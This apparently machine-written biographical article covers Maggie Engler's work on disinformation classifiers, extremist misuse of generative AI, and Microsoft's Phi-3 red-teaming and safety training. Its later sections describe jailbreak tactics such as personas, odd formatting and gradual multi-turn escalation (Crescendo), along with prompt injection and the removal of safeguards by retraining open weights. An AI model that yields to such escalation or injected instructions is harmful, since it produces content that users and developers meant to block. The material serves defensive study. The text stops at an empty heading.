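# Maggie Engler's work on disinformation, red teaming and the Phi-3 "break-fix" safety method

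## Early work on security and disinformation detection, to 2022

Maggie Engler is a machine learning engineer at Microsoft AI who works on the safety of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Engler is one of 31 named contributors to Microsoft's 2024 report on making its Phi-3 models safer. Before that, Engler worked in cybersecurity and disinformation detection, where engineers had already encountered many of the same problems with automated filters.

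The wider field is called trust and safety. According to the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), the term emerged in the US technology sector over the preceding fifteen years to describe teams that try to limit the harm from an online product. The problems are older than the term. Fraud and spam reached email and online shops almost at once, and comment boxes soon brought harassment, hate speech and child sexual abuse material. The field has since widened again to include the abuse of AI systems, which Stanford University's computer science course *CS 152 Trust and Safety* covers along with the abuse of online services.

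Red teaming comes from security. A red team acts as an attacker, or as a user who might bring out harmful behavior in a system, so that the system's owners can fix weaknesses before outsiders find them. A weakness might be an unpatched server in a company network, or a phrasing that gets a language model to explain how to commit a crime.

No team can read everything that people post, so trust and safety work relies on classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. A classifier typically gives each item a score, and its operators flag items that score above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless items but misses more harmful ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually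 harmful. It also depends on how common harmful items are, so when they are rare, precision can be poor even if both rates look excellent.

### From login security to disinformation

Engler took bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering at Stanford University. The student jobs on Engler's *CV* were largely in security and included malware detection at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, a summer programme at the US National Security Agency, and a fuzzing project at the security firm Trail of Bits. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to find the ones that break it, much like an automated form of red teaming. After a year at Cyence, a cyber risk company, Engler worked from September 2018 to December 2019 at Duo Security, using patterns of behaviour to detect fraudulent logins. The biography in the Berkman Klein Center's *2020 Assembly Fellowship*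 describes the task as identifying anomalous login attempts. This is difficult because most anomalies are innocent, such as logins by people who are travelling or have bought a new phone.

Engler began consulting for the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit based in Britain, in September 2019 and was its lead data scientist from January to September 2020. Her job was to detect disinformation narratives, identify their most prolific publishers, and measure those publishers' advertising revenue and reach on social media.

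Engler was also one of 17 fellows that year in Assembly, a programme at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center that approached disinformation as a cybersecurity problem. The Center's *Assembly Fellowship Project Showcase* (2020) lists four projects without matching them to fellows. *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) describes one, on searches that return no authoritative source. *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021) names the six people behind another, a database of disinformation campaigns called Disinfodex. Engler is in neither group. The other two projects were a study of campaigns that defenders had successfully countered and a catalogue of the incentives for spreading inauthentic content. The catalogue is closest to GDI's interests, but Engler's project remains unidentified. Ruling out the two known teams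 proves little, because one fellow appears on both.

Engler worked at Twitter from October 2020 to November 2022, building tools against spam, abuse and manipulation. In January 2022 she also started teaching human-centred data science at the University of Texas at Austin. After a short fellowship at the Center for New Data, a non-profit concerned with protecting democracy, she joined the safety team of the AI company Inflection in February 2023. In the following years she published a report on extremists' use of generative AI and a co-written book. Georgetown University's *Margaret Engler* lists Microsoft AI as her current employer.

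### Disinformation as a business

GDI tries to reduce disinformation by cutting off its advertising revenue. *Identifying Coronavirus Disinformation on Websites*, the eScience Institute's summary of a joint project at the University of Washington, explains the reasoning. Advertisers mostly do not choose the pages on which their ads appear. Automated exchanges place the ads across the web, so a site that draws readers with invented cures earns money from the same brands as a newspaper. GDI argues that advertisers will withdraw if they are shown which sites carry a high risk of disinformation, and that the lost revenue will remove a reason to publish it.

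Advertisers already had a crude tool, which was to block pages that contained particular keywords. In April 2020, "coronavirus" overtook "Trump" as the keyword that the most brands blocked. Nearly all news concerned the pandemic at the time, so the practice deprived reliable outlets of income as well as unreliable ones. A classifier that could tell a news report about the virus from a conspiracy theory about it would help with both parts of GDI's aim.

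The Global Disinformation Index's *How can advertisers disrupt disinformation?* (2020), published the month after Engler left, covers the 519 English-language sites that GDI had identified as having the highest volumes of divisive content. Of these, 189 carried ads. GDI estimated that they would together earn nearly $350,000 a month, and found that Google served ads to almost 60 percent of them. A few large exchanges could therefore cut off much of this money quickly. But the average was only about $1,850 per site per month, and the other 330 sites, nearly two thirds of the list, carried no ads, so something other than advertising kept them publishing. Defunding can be worthwhile, but it would not stop most of the sites on the list.

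### The 2020 coronavirus classifier

In the summer of 2020 Engler and Lucas Wright, a senior researcher at GDI, led a ten-week project at the eScience Institute to build an open source classifier for articles about the coronavirus. Four student fellows developed the models, and two of the institute's scientists, Noah Benson and Vaughn Iverson, gave technical guidance.

The team first had to define disinformation. The term usually implies an intent to deceive, which is hard to infer from text. Engler told Keller-O’Donnell, in *DSSG Team’s Model Will ID Online Coronavirus Disinformation*, that the team had debated the definition at length because it was "a concept that can be subject to different interpretations". They settled on what GDI calls an adversarial narrative. Wright described these as "narratives that commonly leverage false information to sow conflict and promote division". GDI's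 own list included the claims that vaccines cause autism and that the coronavirus began as a bioweapon. This choice made the problem tractable, but it meant the classifier would learn to recognise a kind of story and would not check whether individual statements were true.

According to the eScience Institute, GDI supplied 20,172 articles that it had labelled as disinformation and 14,278 that it had labelled as legitimate, all from March to June 2020. The fellows removed exact duplicates, entries without text and articles in languages other than English, and replaced embedded links with a placeholder. This cleaning required judgement, because duplicated text and stray capitals can themselves be marks of disinformation. It also seems to have removed a much larger share of the disinformation than of the legitimate articles. Disinformation made up well over half of the raw articles but only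 about a third of the test set, though this comparison assumes that the test set was a fair sample of the cleaned data.

A neural network works on numbers, so the team represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The fellows trained their own embeddings, with 300 numbers per word, on a separate collection of more than 574,000 unlabelled articles about the coronavirus. General-purpose embeddings were available, but ones trained on pandemic coverage could reflect how writers were using words such as "mask" or "lab" that spring.

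The classifier itself was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An ordinary recurrent network takes in a text one word at a time and updates a running summary at each step, and by the end of a long article the opening words have almost no influence on that summary. An LSTM adds a memory controlled by "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. At each word,

new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new information),

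while a third gate governs how much of the memory feeds into the next step. Where the forget gate stays close to 1, a detail from the first paragraph can survive to the last. The project's version was bidirectional: it processed each article forwards and backwards before producing a probability that the article was disinformation.

The fellows tried 72 combinations of settings and tested two finished models on 2,420 disinformation and 4,685 legitimate articles held out from training. The eScience Institute reports that the plain LSTM caught 2,274 of the disinformation articles and wrongly flagged 149 legitimate ones, while the version with coronavirus embeddings caught 2,268 and wrongly flagged 131. The team recommended the second model, accepting six more misses in exchange for 18 fewer false alarms. A third design added features such as average sentence length, but the fellows ran out of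 time to tune it.

These results are strong for a summer project, but the labels came from GDI's own mix of automatic and manual sorting, so the scores measure agreement with GDI, including any mistakes it made. The test articles also date from the same four months as the training articles, so the scores don't show how well the model would perform on a narrative that first appeared in July.

### What the error rates mean outside the test set

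The recommended model raised 2,399 flags on the test set, and about 95 percent of them were right. That figure depends on the test set's high share of disinformation, which was one article in three. If an advertising exchange ran the model on 10,000 articles of which 1 percent, or 100, were disinformation, then at the same error rates it would correctly flag about 94 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 277 of the 9,900 legitimate articles, or 2.8 percent. Only about 25 percent of the 371 flags would be right, because there would be so many more legitimate articles than disinformation articles.

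| Share of articles that are disinformation | Correct flags per 10,000 articles | Wrong flags per 10,000 articles | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (as in the test set) | 3,192 | 184 | 95% |
| 10% | 937 | 252 | 79% |
| 1% | 94 | 277 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 279 | 3% |

The break-even point lies near 3 percent. Below that, most flags are mistakes.

Whether this matters depends on what happens after the model flags an article. If the article automatically loses its advertising, three in four of the publishers who lose money have done nothing wrong when 1 percent of articles are disinformation. If the article goes to a human reviewer, the model looks very good, because the reviewer reads 371 articles instead of 10,000 and still sees 94 of the 100 disinformation articles. The project team favored human review and insisted that the classifier was not a stand-alone tool. One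 of the fellows, George Hope Chidziwisano, told Keller-O'Donnell about initially expecting it to work independently, then changing that view after meetings with the people who would use it.

Iverson wanted the threshold "heavily biased away from generating false positives", because a miss leaves one more bad article online, while a wrong flag can do serious financial damage to an innocent party. The team's rule was to choose the model with the lowest false positive rate among those that caught at least 93 percent of disinformation. This did not fully match Iverson's priority, since it set a minimum catch rate but no limit on false positives. A stricter threshold might have suited that priority better. For example, if a hypothetical threshold caught only 70 of the 100 disinformation articles but cut the false positive rate tenfold, about 70 percent of its flags would be right.

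GDI rated whole sites, and the project hoped to feed its classifier into an index of that kind, where individual false positives would matter less. A legitimate site with 1,000 articles would receive about 28 wrong flags, far fewer than a site that published disinformation every day. This assumes that the errors are spread evenly across sites, and the team suspected they were not. They had no time to study the false positives properly, but one they examined was a legitimate article about disinformation. An outlet that specialised in debunking might therefore be flagged often, and its editors would struggle to contest the flags because a neural network gives no readable reason for its output. The team planned a dispute process.

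They also called for periodic retraining on recent articles, because disinformation narratives change fast, but did not specify how often. Reviewers' corrections can provide fresh labels for retraining, and a drop in the share of flags that reviewers uphold is an early sign that the model is out of date.

Engler is similarly cautious in a chapter on automated systems and AI, part of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) curriculum for people who work in the field. TSPA credits the chapter to Engler, Jeff Lazarus and James Gresham. They acknowledge that automation can process far more content than any human reviewer, but argue that it is not always the right way to enforce policy and that such new tools often call for extra caution. They also list the costs, including hiring and keeping machine learning developers and labelling and storing data.

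### The dispute over ratings

Critics object that such ratings punish lawful speech. An essay from the American Foreign Policy Council makes the same criticism of efforts to counter disinformation in general, arguing that liberals have appointed themselves arbiters of truth and reflexively dismiss anything that questions left-wing orthodoxy. One of its examples is the theory that the coronavirus leaked from a laboratory. This theory differs from the bioweapon story on GDI's list, but the two share most of their vocabulary, and a text classifier has to separate them by wording alone.

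GDI replied in 2020 that free speech includes no right to payment, so advertisers may decline to fund what people say. Advertisers use the ratings as information and, according to the eScience Institute, set their own thresholds for risk. This is a sound answer to the charge of censorship, as far as it goes, because a brand that moves its ads has silenced nobody. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about error. GDI meant to share the coronavirus model through an alliance of advertisers, agencies and platforms, and when many buyers rely on one rating, a mistake in it costs a publisher far more than losing a single advertiser would. Iverson, who was part of the project, had the same worry about innocent parties.

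The dispute over the Global Disinformation Index's (GDI) ratings has since moved to governments and courts. On 23 December 2025, more than five years after Engler left GDI, the US State Department imposed a visa ban on GDI's chief executive, Clare Melford. Melford responded in February 2026 that giving advertisers a choice was free-market capitalism, not censorship. In July, GDI welcomed a US federal court's decision to stay the immigration policy behind the ban on Melford and other civil society leaders. The stay suspends a travel policy without finally deciding the case, and it does not settle whether GDI's ratings are fair.

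## Writing on the misuse of generative AI, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, seven months after Engler joined Inflection, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) published her report, *Considerations of the Impacts of Generative AI on Online Terrorism and Extremism* (Engler, 2023). GIFCT is a non-profit led by technology companies. The report covers how terrorists and violent extremists might use generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Engler worked with GIFCT's Red Team Working Group but is the only named author.

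Thorley (2023), in *GIFCT Red Team Working Group*, describes a panel of experts from technology companies, civil society and government who imagined how terrorists might use generative AI, social media, decentralised networks, end-to-end encryption and 3D printing in about two years' time. The group's name is a little misleading, because nobody in it attacked a model. The forecasts ran to about the autumn of 2025, so readers can check them against later evidence.

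### Propaganda, recruitment and malware

Engler began with propaganda. A convincing deepfake, a synthetic image or recording of a real person, once took hundreds of pictures of the target and a lot of manual editing, but by 2023 it took only a written description. In January of that year the start-up ElevenLabs announced $2 million in funding for its voice generator. Just over a week later, users of the message board 4chan were circulating fake recordings of celebrities, including one of the actor Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. Engler also warned of the "liar's dividend", which means that a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist.

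Translation was a less obvious worry. Extremist groups have long struggled to find skilled translators, and Engler thought language models could virtually eliminate that barrier. The same models help moderators, because they can learn to recognise a type of content from far fewer examples than older classifiers needed. But they remained much worse at this in languages such as Urdu and Amharic, which are scarce in their training data. That scarcity presumably hurts translation into those languages too, so it is unclear whether extremists or moderators gain more.

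Generated variants can also defeat hash matching, one of the main ways platforms catch known extremist material. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. GIFCT runs a database of hashes, so that once one company has identified a terrorist video, others can recognise copies without passing the video around. With the simplest hashes, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Platforms can instead use perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look similar. If each hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros, a platform might treat two images as the same when no more than 30 digits differ, which would cover a resized or slightly brightened copy. But an image generator can redraw the whole scene while keeping its message, and the new hash may differ in a hundred places. Raising the limit would catch more variants but also start to match innocent pictures,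 the same trade-off as in the 2020 coronavirus classifier.

Engler compared language models with the bots that extremist groups already used for recruitment. An ordinary bot posts prewritten messages to attract attention, and a human takes over the account when somebody replies, so human time limits how many people a group can talk to. A language model could hold the conversations itself, and Engler was particularly concerned about lone individuals who already sympathised with a group. In 2023, such an operation would still take some technical skill. Metadata, such as when and from where an account posts, might also reveal it. Engler had used similar patterns of behaviour to find fraudulent logins at Duo Security.

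The third threat was malware. After several attempts, researchers at the security firm CyberArk had got ChatGPT to write some and then to keep altering the code to make it harder for security software to detect. Engler was cautious about what this meant for terrorist groups, whose hacking had mostly been crude. They had defaced the websites of Australian businesses and broadcast a song on a Swedish radio station. Their best-known success, taking over the US Central Command's Twitter and YouTube accounts, probably owed more to a weak password than to skill. Engler judged that generative AI was unlikely "for now" to enable nontechnical people to exploit security flaws, since they could find the same snippets of code on forums. She thought this might change as models improved.

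### A change in the economics

Engler's central argument is that these dangers predate generative AI. Propagandists already misled people, recruiters looked for the vulnerable, and criminals abused digital systems. In Engler's view, generative AI makes these activities cheaper, faster and easier, and improves their results.

Phishing, in which a criminal sends fake messages to trick people into handing over money or passwords, shows why that matters. A campaign makes money when

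chance of success × value of a success > cost per message.

If one tailored message in 1,000 brings in $500, each message is worth 50 cents on average. When a person needs ten minutes to write each one, the campaign loses money at any wage above $3 an hour. If a model writes each message for one cent, the campaign makes an average of 49 cents per message, so the same trick becomes profitable against people who were previously not worth targeting. Engler also expected the messages to improve in quality, which would make each one more likely to succeed.

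Recruiters and propagandists don't usually sell anything, so for them generative AI saves the time of translators, video editors and people who can hold a conversation. The argument depends on the assumption that a shortage of such people was what held these groups back.

### Remedies and their limits

Developers can train a model to refuse requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In a variant, another AI model compares the answers. Engler reported that both methods measurably improve resistance to hostile prompts. But older models stay in circulation after developers fix newer ones, and some people deliberately build models without safeguards. The social network Gab, popular with white supremacists, already offered an image generator and was promising more models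 with no hate speech filters.

The report's most practical advice, which Engler drew from this, was to assume that open models good enough for extremists will become smaller, cheaper and easier to use. Engler thought it worthwhile for companies to put safeguards on their own chatbots, but these do not prevent misuse of a model running on somebody's own computer. The advice is somewhat relevant to Engler's later work on Phi-3, a family of small models that anyone can download.

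If safeguards cannot stop people from producing the material, platforms might at least detect it. The major social networks had banned misleading manipulated media, but they had to find it to enforce the bans, and generators are producing fewer of the flaws that once gave it away. AI-written text was even harder to detect. OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023 to distinguish it from human writing, but the classifier correctly identified only 26 percent of AI-written texts. Engler did not give its false positive rate.

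OpenAI was also working on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. In one simple design, a secret key and the previous word together divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words. Ordinary writing would have about 100 of them in a 200-word text. If the model chooses them 70 percent of the time, its text would have about 140, far more than chance would produce.

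Engler doubted that such a watermark would survive even minor edits, like replacing a few words. That seems too pessimistic for long texts in this simple design. Replacing 20 scattered words disturbs at most 40 of the 200 choices, because each change also affects the next word, and the expected count only falls to about 132. Replacing 70 words lowers it to about 112, which could easily be chance. Even unedited, a short social media post would offer much less evidence. Engler also questioned whether a watermark would make the writing worse, since it sometimes pushes the model away from the best word. A watermark also only works if the developer builds it in, which the makers of an extremist model have no reason to do.

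Finally, Engler called for public campaigns on digital literacy, because many casual users did not know about synthetic audio and video and few could recognise it. She also wanted civil society groups and academics to keep studying how extremists use the technology. However, teaching people that any recording might be fake may also make them more likely to believe false claims that a real recording is fake.

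Engler concluded that no remedy or combination of remedies would remove the risk entirely. Companies could only manage it, by combining these measures with shared threat intelligence and by considering safety from the start of product design. Engler also recommended that GIFCT's hash database evolve and that more companies adopt it. This recommendation is consistent with the warning about variants, because extremists still repost old material and hash matching still catches the copies.

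### The forecasts two years on

About two years later, David Wells, a security consultant who formerly led research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, reviewed the evidence in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025). He found that terrorists and violent extremists had taken up generative AI more slowly than many people expected, and that their use was still "largely ad hoc and experimental".

Propaganda was the most common use. Islamic State's Khorasan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but the format did not catch on. Islamic State supporters translated and repackaged articles from the group's newspaper, much as Engler had predicted, though mostly without official involvement. The far right used generated images more widely, but an analysis that Wells cites found such content in only about 2 percent of posts on X by a range of British far-right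 groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

More importantly, Wells saw little evidence of a surge in extremist material, better targeting of new audiences or more persuasive propaganda. The amount of material is the most useful test because detectors are poor. Researchers could easily miss AI-written posts, but they should be able to see a large rise in the total, whoever or whatever wrote it. Private recruitment is harder to judge because a chatbot that befriends people in direct messages leaves little public trace. Wells still considered chatbots a significant future risk.

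Wells also examined three cases of offline violence or attempted violence from 2025: an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland and an improvised bomb thrown onto subway tracks in New York. Each case had some sign that the suspect had used AI to prepare. The public evidence did not show that AI had provided anything hard to get elsewhere, and it was unclear whether at least two of the cases were terrorism.

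Organised criminals adopted generative AI much faster than terrorists did. They used deepfakes for fraud, generated child sexual abuse material in vast quantities and bought "dark" language models sold without safeguards. Wells used this contrast to test explanations for the terrorists' slowness. Cost and skill are unlikely to be the main obstacles, since many of the tools are free and easy to use. Moderation probably isn't the main obstacle either, because platforms that fail to remove ordinary extremist content are unlikely to remove all AI-generated extremist content. Ideology might play a part, as criminals have fewer scruples about which tools they use. Terrorist groups may also find that their existing methods work well enough.

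The economic argument has held up better for crime than for terrorism. Fraudsters make money from each extra victim, so they have an immediate reason to deceive more people when deception gets cheaper. A terrorist group that already produces enough propaganda gains little from producing ten times as much. Engler correctly described what the tools would make possible, but lower costs matter only to people whom cost was holding back. Wells expected more cases involving AI as it became part of everyday life, though some would show only that extremists use the same tools as everybody else.

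Engler's judgement that models were unlikely to help nontechnical people exploit security flaws is now out of date, although the words "for now" allowed for that. Wells reported that by September 2025 generative AI had lowered the technical bar for a range of cybercrimes, including through "vibe-hacking", in which a person describes a goal in ordinary language and leaves much of the technical work to an AI system. Models have become far better at hacking since then. What an unskilled person can do today depends much more on which models they can get and how well the safeguards work. None of Wells's examples of terrorist AI use involved hacking, so the ability seems to have become available before terrorists began to use it.

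### *Introduction to Generative AI*

Engler's longest work on these subjects is *Introduction to Generative AI* (Dhamani and Engler, 2024), a book for readers with no technical experience, written with Numa Dhamani, a specialist in natural language processing. The second edition (Dhamani and Engler, 2025) appeared in December 2025 and has 480 pages, up from 336. The publisher, Manning, prints praise for the two editions from the chief executive of Microsoft AI, the head of Microsoft's AI Red Team, a member of the Global Disinformation Index and a professor at the University of Texas, among others. Engler has worked at all three institutions, so these comments are not independent reviews.

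The book traces many of the models' faults to their training data. Developers gather more web text than anyone can check, and it contains prejudice, false claims and personal details. English dominates, so models perform worse in many other languages. Models also memorise some passages, especially rare ones, and an attacker can sometimes extract a real person's name or phone number. Manning's *Data privacy and safety*, an outline of the relevant chapter, lists several defences and a weakness for most of them. A blocklist misses patterns that nobody thought to include. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the influence of any one person's data, can make the model less useful. Goldfish Loss, a newer method, leaves some words out of the calculation that drives training, so the model is not trained to reproduce a passage word for word.

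Options for limiting harmful answers range from filtering the training data to blocking bad outputs with a classifier. Between these is safety post-training, which teaches an already trained model how to handle dangerous requests. The outline describes a balance between being helpful, harmless and honest; a model that refuses every request, for example, is harmless but doesn't help anyone.

In *Misuse and adversarial attacks*, Dhamani and Engler divide misuse into intentional and unintentional. They open the chapter by drawing on both of Engler's former fields, remarking that cybersecurity and disinformation have shown people to be "endlessly creative" with new tools. The chapter also covers adversarial narratives, the basis of GDI's definition of disinformation. On hacking, the second edition goes further than Engler did in 2023, repeating the economic argument without the reassurance about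 unskilled attackers. According to Manning's outline of the chapter, generative AI is lowering the barrier to cybercrime, and attackers are turning from inventing new methods to using proven ones faster and more cheaply.

Unintentional misuse mostly comes from trusting a model too much. Language models predict likely words without checking facts, so they sometimes produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. These are especially harmful in law, medicine and finance. A lawyer, for example, might cite a case that doesn't exist. One remedy in the book is to train models to express uncertainty. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model would always score better on average by guessing.

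Attackers can also exploit hallucinations. A coding assistant may recommend a software package that does not exist, and an attacker who anticipates the mistake can publish malicious code under that name. A programmer who trusts the assistant will then install it. The book recommends checking every suggested package against an official registry. This advice is typical of the book, which treats responsible deployment as a shared responsibility. Developers should explain what their models cannot do and monitor for misuse, organisations should keep people involved in important decisions, and users should verify what they are told.

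The book compares the GDPR, Europe's broad data protection law, with the American mix of state laws and industry rules. The outline of the privacy chapter treats legal compliance as a minimum and calls for oversight throughout a system's life. The law may not be enough. For example, the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but a model has no single record to delete, because training spreads the influence of each text across millions or billions of numbers. Researchers have tried to run training in reverse on the unwanted text to make the model less likely to produce it, but this often damages the model's other abilities and still fails to remove the information completely. The only reliable method so far is to retrain the model without the data.

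Both Manning editions also consider how countries might govern AI together. Their chapters on the future, *What's next for AI and LLMs* in the first edition and *The future of responsible AI* in the second, open with a cautionary example from 1995, when the astronomer Clifford Stoll dismissed the idea that the internet would replace newspapers or change how governments work. Dhamani and Engler reply that the internet did far more than Stoll expected, for better and for worse.

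Manning's *Introduction to Generative AI, Second Edition* has eleven chapters, up from nine in the first edition. The two new chapters cover prompt engineering, the craft of writing effective instructions for a model, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The book also expands its coverage of reasoning models, data governance, creators' rights and the effects of AI on work and education. Agents bring their own risks, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will process, such as a web page. The user may have done nothing wrong, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to get the model to break its safety rules.

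The misuse chapter also gained a section on red teaming, which is not among the headings of the first edition's version, Manning's *Misuse and adversarial attacks*. In red teaming, testers might give a model a persona, use unusual formatting or steer it towards a forbidden subject over several turns, by hand or with automated tools. Developers can then respond with more safety training, clearer standing instructions or a separate filter. A filter is quicker to add than more training, but it leaves the model unchanged, and anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter.

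## How the Phi-3 break-fix cycle worked, 2024

In July 2024 Microsoft published a report on how it had made its Phi-3 language models safer. The contributors were 12 people from the team that built the models, 17 from the company's AI Red Team, including Engler, and two from its Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft did not say who did what, so credit for the method goes to the whole group.

### Engler's move to Microsoft

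Engler probably joined Microsoft between late March and July 2024. Notices for two talks still give Inflection as her employer: UT Austin's *Unveiling Generative AI* (2024), for an event in February, and Austin Forum's *Discussion of “Introduction to Generative AI”* (2024), for one on 20 March. On 19 March, Microsoft put Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, in charge of its consumer AI business and hired most of the start-up's staff, according to Bass's *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder* (2024). Bass does not name Engler, but the timing is consistent with her being among them. Microsoft released the smallest Phi-3 model in April and the two larger ones in May, so much of the testing may have been over when Engler arrived.

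Georgetown University lists Engler as a Member of Technical Staff at Microsoft AI. Engler leads technical safety for consumer Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, according to SXSW's *Safety and Security in the Age of AI Autonomy* (2025), the listing for a talk with Dhamani on 18 March 2026. The listing is the latest dated evidence of the role. The job is in a product division, whereas the AI Red Team tests products that others build, so Engler either changed teams after Phi-3 or helped the red team from elsewhere in the company.

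### Why a small model needs its own safeguards

The first Phi-3 models have 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At half a byte per parameter, the smallest needs about 1.9 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Microsoft released all three as open-weight models, so anyone can download and modify them.

A company's filters and bans work on its own servers, but not on a copy of the model on somebody's laptop. The only protection sure to come with that copy is what the company trained into the model, and further training can weaken it. The Phi-3 team therefore advised developers to add their own classifiers and to test the models again for each use.

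The team also argued that releasing Phi-3 would add little to the overall risk, since larger, more advanced models and other open information were already available. This is reasonable for dangerous information, because a small model is unlikely to provide any that larger ones can't. The argument is less convincing on cost. Engler had argued in 2023 that generative AI mattered chiefly because it made existing abuses cheaper, and a model that runs on a phone costs very little to use and can run without a company monitoring it.

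### Preparing the safety data

Each round of the break-fix cycle had five stages. The model team prepared safety data, trained the model on it, and measured the results. The red team then attacked the most promising version. Together, the red team's findings and the measurements showed which weaknesses to work on in the next round. Microsoft now includes the method in its AI security guidance for other organisations.

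In an invented example, a model refuses to write an insulting message about a named classmate, but writes the same insults as a song if the user first spends a few turns on harmless lyrics. The red team discovers this weakness in one round, and the trainers must address it in the next. All the figures for this example are also invented.

The model team started from public collections of prompts and answers, modified them, and added its own data. One public collection, BeaverTails, labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which is useful because an answer can be both helpful and harmful, such as a clear, accurate guide to committing a crime. As the rounds went on, the model team made more data to target the problems the red team had found.

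To fix the song weakness, the trainers might write 400 conversations that drift from innocent lyrics towards cruelty, each with a good reply and a bad one. They would also want perhaps 200 in which the user has a legitimate purpose, such as a teasing birthday song or a scene about bullying for a school play. Without these, the model could learn to refuse any song about a real person. Earlier experiments with Meta's Llama models had shown that a few hundred safety examples could make a model much safer, but that too many made it refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. The Phi-3 trainers also mixed the safety data with ordinary examples of good and bad answers, which helps a model stay useful for other tasks.

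### Training on good and bad answers

The trainers used the data in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they showed the model prompts with good answers and adjusted its parameters to make those answers more likely, one word at a time. Training reduces the loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss falls from about 1.61 to 0.22.

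Fine-tuning on good answers gives the model no direct information about bad ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each pair,

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))]).

In this formula, x is the prompt, a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. In the song example, x is the conversation up to the request for insults, a is a reply that declines and offers a different song, and b is the cruel song. π(a|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a after x. π₀(a|x) is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began, gives to a after x, and π(b|x) and π₀(b|x) are the corresponding probabilities for b. The trainers choose β, a positive number that controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the model. The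 function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The trainers average the loss over all the pairs.

Each of the two inner logarithms, or log-ratios, measures how far training has moved one answer. At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that training brings the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected one's to −3. The good reply is now about seven times as likely as before, and the cruel song is about a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1,

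0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622, and −log 0.622 ≈ 0.474.

Older methods train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. DPO skips that step by treating β times the log-ratio as the reward. Under this reward, the 0.622 implies a 62 percent chance that a person would prefer the good answer, up from 50 percent at the start of training. If β were 0.5, the same movement would bring the loss down to about 0.079, leaving little to gain from moving further. A low β therefore lets training take the model further from its starting point.

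A known weakness of the formula is that it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 give the same loss of 0.474, even though the good reply has become less likely than it was before training. The model must then be giving more probability to answers outside the pair, which could be anything. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has become safer, so somebody has to check what it now writes.

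### Choosing a release candidate

The model team tested new versions in a range of ways and used the results to choose release candidates for the red team. In some tests, one language model played the user and another graded the conversation. XSTest, a public benchmark, combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, so it can reveal both over-refusal and harmful compliance.

In the invented case, the share of song conversations that end in insults might fall from 60 to 8 percent, while refusals of harmless songs rise from 3 to 15 percent. Because of the added refusals, the team would probably add more birthday songs and train again. If it measured only the insults, it would miss this problem and send this version straight to the red team.

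### Four kinds of attack

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the AI Red Team from cybersecurity experts in 2018. According to Ray, in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the team later joined with researchers studying biased and offensive output, and added a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist. Together, its members speak 17 languages. They play characters ranging from a teenager pulling a prank to a known adversary trying to steal data.

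For Phi-3 the team used two characters, a low-skilled adversary and an intermediate one, and tested each in single messages and in longer conversations.

| | Single message | Conversation of several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled adversary | Asks for harmful content in plain language | Keeps asking, with ordinary follow-up questions |
| Intermediate adversary | Disguises the request or borrows a published jailbreak | Starts with something harmless and escalates gradually |

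The low-skilled adversary matters because most people who might misuse a chatbot don't know any tricks, and some users run into harmful content without wanting it. The intermediate adversary has read about other people's tricks and tries them out. Both work through the chat window. With an open-weight model, a more skilled attacker could instead use the parameters to calculate an effective attack, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The four scenarios don't cover these attacks.

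Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. If it had a 2 percent chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, independently of the others, it would have about an 18 percent chance of giving at least one in ten turns. The real risk can be higher because each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues. In April 2024, three Microsoft researchers described a form of gradual escalation called Crescendo, which exploits this by building on the model's earlier replies. The song weakness is a mild version of Crescendo.

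### What the red team automated

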